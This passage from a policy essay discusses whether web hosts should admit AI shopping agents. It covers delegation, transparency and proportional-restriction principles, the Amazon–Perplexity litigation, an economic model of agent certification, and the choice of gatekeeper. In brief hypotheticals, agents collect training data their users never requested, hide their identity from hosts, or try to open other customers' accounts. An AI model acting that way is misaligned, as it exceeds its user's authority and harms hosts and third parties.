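Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that hosts have almost unlimited discretion to turn agents away. Hosts rely on laws and terms of service that predate AI agents and mainly target scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. A scraper usually serves the company that runs it, whereas a purchasing agent serves a customer who already has an account and could place the same order by hand. Pattison and colleagues think this difference calls for new rules and propose three principles.

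Under *delegation*, anyone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. The agent exercises the user's right, not its own, just as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. It has to stay within the user's instructions and any limits on the user. If the purchasing agent also collected training data for its provider, it would lose this protection, because the office manager never asked for that.

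Hosts can stop customers from lending an account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues argue that lending it to an agent is different, because the friend may get something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. But the agent's provider can still gain. Meta hopes to collect fees on the purchases that Muse completes, while an ordinary browser takes no share. The argument is more convincing when the provider's only income from the agent is the customer's subscription.

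*Transparency* would require hosts to disclose which agents they admit or block, and why, and would require agents to identify themselves and the people who authorised them. If a marketplace secretly slowed the practice's agent, the office manager might blame the agent and never think of trying another marketplace. If an agent hides what it is, the host can't tell it from a scraper with a stolen password.

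*Proportional restriction* requires a host to justify each limit by a concrete risk. The evidence can come from past incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. The limit must advance its stated aim, it must be the mildest measure that would do so, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy are acceptable reasons, and keeping a support group for humans only is one in exceptional cases. Protecting the host's own agent is not an acceptable reason, and Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising income is one, since people may already use ad blockers.

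This last principle makes a ban hard to defend wherever a $50 cap would be enough, so it generally favours stages over exclusion. But the cap needs evidence too. The frequent failures in Visa's shopping test would justify a cap on unknown shopping agents, but would be a poor reason to hold back an agent that had since passed a similar test. Hosts would therefore have to let some agents skip stages.

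### What hosts stand to lose

Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Most automated AI traffic still comes from sources other than agents. By one estimate, training-data scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents working for users. Hosts that cannot distinguish agents from scrapers have to pay to serve both.

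Hosts also answer to their other users, and sellers will blame the marketplace if a customer's agent exposes their records. Admitting a dangerous agent is also a worse mistake than refusing a safe one. If the marketplace refuses a safe agent, the practice loses some time shopping by hand, but if it admits a dangerous one, thousands of people could lose private data that nobody can recover. Because that harm would be permanent, the marketplace should not wait for proof of harm before refusing an agent.

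The host's most serious difficulty is that it cannot inspect the agent. The provider controls the model, the instructions and the updates, while the host sees only requests. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was doing ordinary research, and little in its task would have warned the portal's operator. A rule that makes hosts produce evidence before they refuse an agent puts the burden on the party with less information. It would be fairer to ask the provider for evidence first.

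American law mostly favours the hosts. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept this and want legislators to change the rule for agents that users have authorised. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a website and its visitor.

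### Amazon and Perplexity in court

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Comet shows how hard it is to separate security from competition. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon had also launched its own AI agents in 2025. The Indian Express reported that Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out shoppers' assistants that do not look at advertising.

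Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the assistant. Amazon cited an earlier case in which a court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, found no perfect precedent. It rejected Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law partly because that reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

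Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The judges took their clearest description of the software from McSherry, Noble and Crocker's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity on behalf of Mozilla and others.

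The court also called Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. Smith thought any damage to Amazon's reputation was remote, partly because customers had chosen the assistant themselves. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Perplexity said that the expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. The case was at an early stage, so Amazon may yet find better evidence, but it already had enormous technical resources and every reason to present its best examples, and it presented few.

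In July, Pattison and colleagues saw the injunction against Perplexity as a step towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. The August ruling left open whether both permissions are required, because the judges decided only that Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* suggests that hosts may now have to rely on such terms and on technical measures.

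In September, Amazon blocked Muse and took Perplexity back to court. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app sells to its own customers, while Muse acts for someone who already has an Amazon account.

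Some of Amazon's complaints are stronger than others. It says that Muse does not identify itself, which would break the transparency principle. It also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which sounds more like a commercial concern. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Customers and sellers cannot check that claim, but an independent assessor could.

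Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full appeals court to reconsider. After that request failed, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

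Neither company had much reason to cooperate first. If Perplexity had identified its assistant, Amazon could have blocked it. While the assistant stayed hidden, Amazon could not easily give it limited access. A law that required only identification would make blocking easier, and one that required only admission would leave hosts unable to grant access in stages. The AI AGENT Act would sensibly require both.

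### When should access depend on certification?

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, turn this conflict into an economic model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up tasks, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform improves its security. Nobody can recover these investments or fix them fully in a contract. The value the three create together is

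V = B · *i*_U^α_U · *i*_A^α_A · *i*_P^α_P,

where *B* sets the scale, each *i* is one party's investment, and each α measures how much that investment matters. The α values add up to less than 1, so returns diminish. The agent also causes expected harm of

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁*i*_A),

which starts at ρ₀ and falls as the provider invests more. The parties divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join.

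If the platform controls access, it can block the agent after the user and provider have invested and so claim a larger share. They expect this and invest too little, a problem economists call "hold-up". If the user controls access, they can achieve something without the platform's cooperation, so they invest more. But the provider still spends too little on safety because it does not bear all the harm its agent causes.

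Under *certified delegation*, the platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent's expected harm is at or below a published limit, K̄. For an agent to qualify, its provider must invest at least (ρ₀/K̄ − 1)/ρ₁, and its user must have authorised it and be able to revoke its access. Zhang and Xu compare the three arrangements with an ideal in which everyone invests the right amount.

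| Who controls access | Provider's investment | Expected harm | Total welfare | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 0.043 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 0.041 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certification at the best standard | 1.96 | 0.020 | 9.86 | 9.5% |
| Ideal | 1.89 | 0.020 | 10.90 | None |

Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real market. The advantage of certification over user control is 0.87. Nearly all of that comes from making the provider invest more, and only 0.021 comes from lower harm.

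This depends on the doubtful assumption that making an agent better at shopping also makes it safer. The model uses one number for a provider's investment in usefulness and in safety. The attack on Hugging Face shows that greater ability can let agents do more damage. The model also limits expected harm to 0.15, even if the provider invests nothing. That is under 2% of the value created in any of the arrangements. Rare but enormous losses could make platform control look much better.

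The best arrangement also varies with the setting. In an example based on a messaging service, where an agent would read messages from people who never agreed to it, platform control and user control do almost equally well. Certification still does better than both, again mainly because it raises investment.

Certification beats both alternatives in only about 17% of the range of standards tested in the main example. At the best standard, the provider is better off without a certificate unless it receives help, such as a subsidy or lower access fees. A regulator would therefore have to set the standard quite accurately without knowing the true costs and risks, and then persuade providers to meet it.

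Zhang and Xu discuss several ways in which certification could fail, along with possible safeguards.

| Risk | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is too lenient | Unsafe agents gain protected access | Monitoring, liability and suspension after certification |
| The standard is too strict | Providers do not apply, and hosts can refuse them as before | Lighter checks for low-risk tasks; subsidies for safety work |
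| A host or provider captures the certifier | The standard keeps out competitors | Published rules, limits on conflicts of interest and public oversight |
| The standard becomes outdated | It misses new kinds of attack | Regular reviews, and immediate changes after serious failures |
| The test gives a wrong result | A safe agent fails or an unsafe one passes | Appeals, new tests and continued monitoring |

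### Who pays for the gate?

Zhang and Xu's model includes a fixed cost for certification but doesn't estimate it in dollars. Google expected its security assessments of outside apps to cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more, which offers a rough comparison, though assessing an agent could cost much more or less. At those prices, a provider with 5,000 customers would pay $3 to $15 per customer, and one with 50 customers would pay $300 to $1,500. If every monthly model update required a full assessment, the annual bill would be $180,000 to $900,000.

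Small providers also have less evidence to show a certifier. Zhang and Xu find that when tests are noisy, a certifier that demands high confidence is effectively applying a stricter standard, which is harder to meet with a short record. In their model, the providers that choose certification are those with lower compliance costs. In practice, a company's costs may be low because it is large, even if its agent is no safer.

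The burden is heaviest for people who run their own agents on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. If the office manager did this, she would have to pay for the whole assessment herself, and changing the agent's instructions might invalidate it. A $15,000 review makes no sense for an agent limited to $50 orders. The marketplace could instead take a refundable deposit of $150, equal to the weekly cap at the small-orders stage. The deposit would not cover stolen data, so the agent should still have no access to other people's records.

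Some people need to stay anonymous, such as an employee reading about how to report a crime at work. Pattison and colleagues would let an agent prove that somebody has authorised it without revealing who. This is enough for reading public pages, where the host mainly needs a rate limit, but not for promotion, because a host cannot build a record for someone it never recognises. A credential could give the user a separate lasting pseudonym at each host, which hosts could not link together. The user could then earn trust without revealing a name, although a bad record would not follow them to other hosts.

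Users abroad could be shut out if their agent's provider has to pay for a second assessment. Suppose a clinic in Kenya uses an agent certified by a local body that an American marketplace does not recognise. The provider would have to pay for another assessment or give up that marketplace, and would probably give it up if it had few customers there. The marketplace could reduce this problem by accepting the original test results, or by admitting the agent at a low stage and judging it by the orders it places. The main burden on the clinic would then be delay.

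These exclusions could also widen existing inequalities. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that weaker agents do worse when negotiating with stronger ones. If only expensive agents can pass the gates, customers who cannot afford them may have to negotiate without an agent.

### Four possible gatekeepers

Zhang and Xu compare certification by platforms, governments and independent assessors. An industry body is a fourth possibility.

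| Gatekeeper | Incentives | Expertise | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each host | Wants to prevent losses, but may want to exclude rivals | Knows its own systems best | Can suspend an agent in seconds | Usually only to the host itself or a court |
| Industry body | Wants a trusted market, but large members may dominate | Can combine many hosts' records | Fast in an emergency, slower when members must agree | Depends on its own rules |
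| Public regulator | Has no product to protect, but may face political pressure | May lack technical staff and current data | Usually slow | Strong if the law gives reasons, deadlines and access to courts |
| Independent certifiers under public supervision | Depend on fees from the companies they assess | Can specialise in testing agents | Faster than a regulator, slower than a host | Can go first to the certifier and then to the regulator |

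A host can review agents cheaply and with good information, but a provider that it rejects has little recourse. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deceptive if a host promises its customers full access. That would discourage concealment, but it would not cover a host that openly banned every outside agent, because the host would not have deceived anyone.

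An industry body could spare small providers from repeating the same test for every host. However, a mistaken rejection would hurt them more, because it could shut an agent out of every member's site. Competition law generally treats joint exclusion by rivals more strictly than one company's refusal, but a small provider could go out of business before a lawsuit ended. A body run by the largest shops would also have its members' bots to protect, a conflict of interest that Wikipedia's volunteer panel largely avoids because it has no commercial bots.

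A regulator can offer the fairest appeal, but it would struggle to assess every new version of every agent. The Federal Aviation Administration's repeated delays over drone flights beyond the operator's sight show how slowly a regulator can move even when a law sets a deadline. Independent certifiers could work faster but may be reluctant to fail the companies that pay them, as TRUSTe's record suggests. Providers that can choose their certifier may also pick the most lenient one. A regulator could weaken both incentives by assigning certifiers at random.

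Zhang and Xu favour independent certification when a platform competes with the agents it admits, but would accept the platform's own review for low-risk uses where it has little reason to exclude anyone. Amazon sells its own agents, so its refusals deserve outside review. Even with outside review, a platform should keep the power to suspend an agent immediately, because no certifier could have reacted in time to the July attacks.

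The decisions can therefore go to different bodies. Certifiers would judge whether an agent meets a published standard, the host would enforce limits and stop dangerous activity, and a regulator would settle disputes. If the practice's agent tried to open other customers' accounts, the marketplace could suspend it at once and send the provider the relevant logs. If the marketplace produced no evidence within, say, five days, the agent would return to its previous stage. If the provider disputed the evidence, the regulator could have three weeks to decide, about as long as California allows for a hearing on a suspended driverless permit.

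This procedure would be excessive for a small online shop. Customers can easily buy elsewhere, and the cost of assessing agents and defending refusals could exceed what the agents spend there. Small hosts should remain free to turn agents away, as long as they do so openly.
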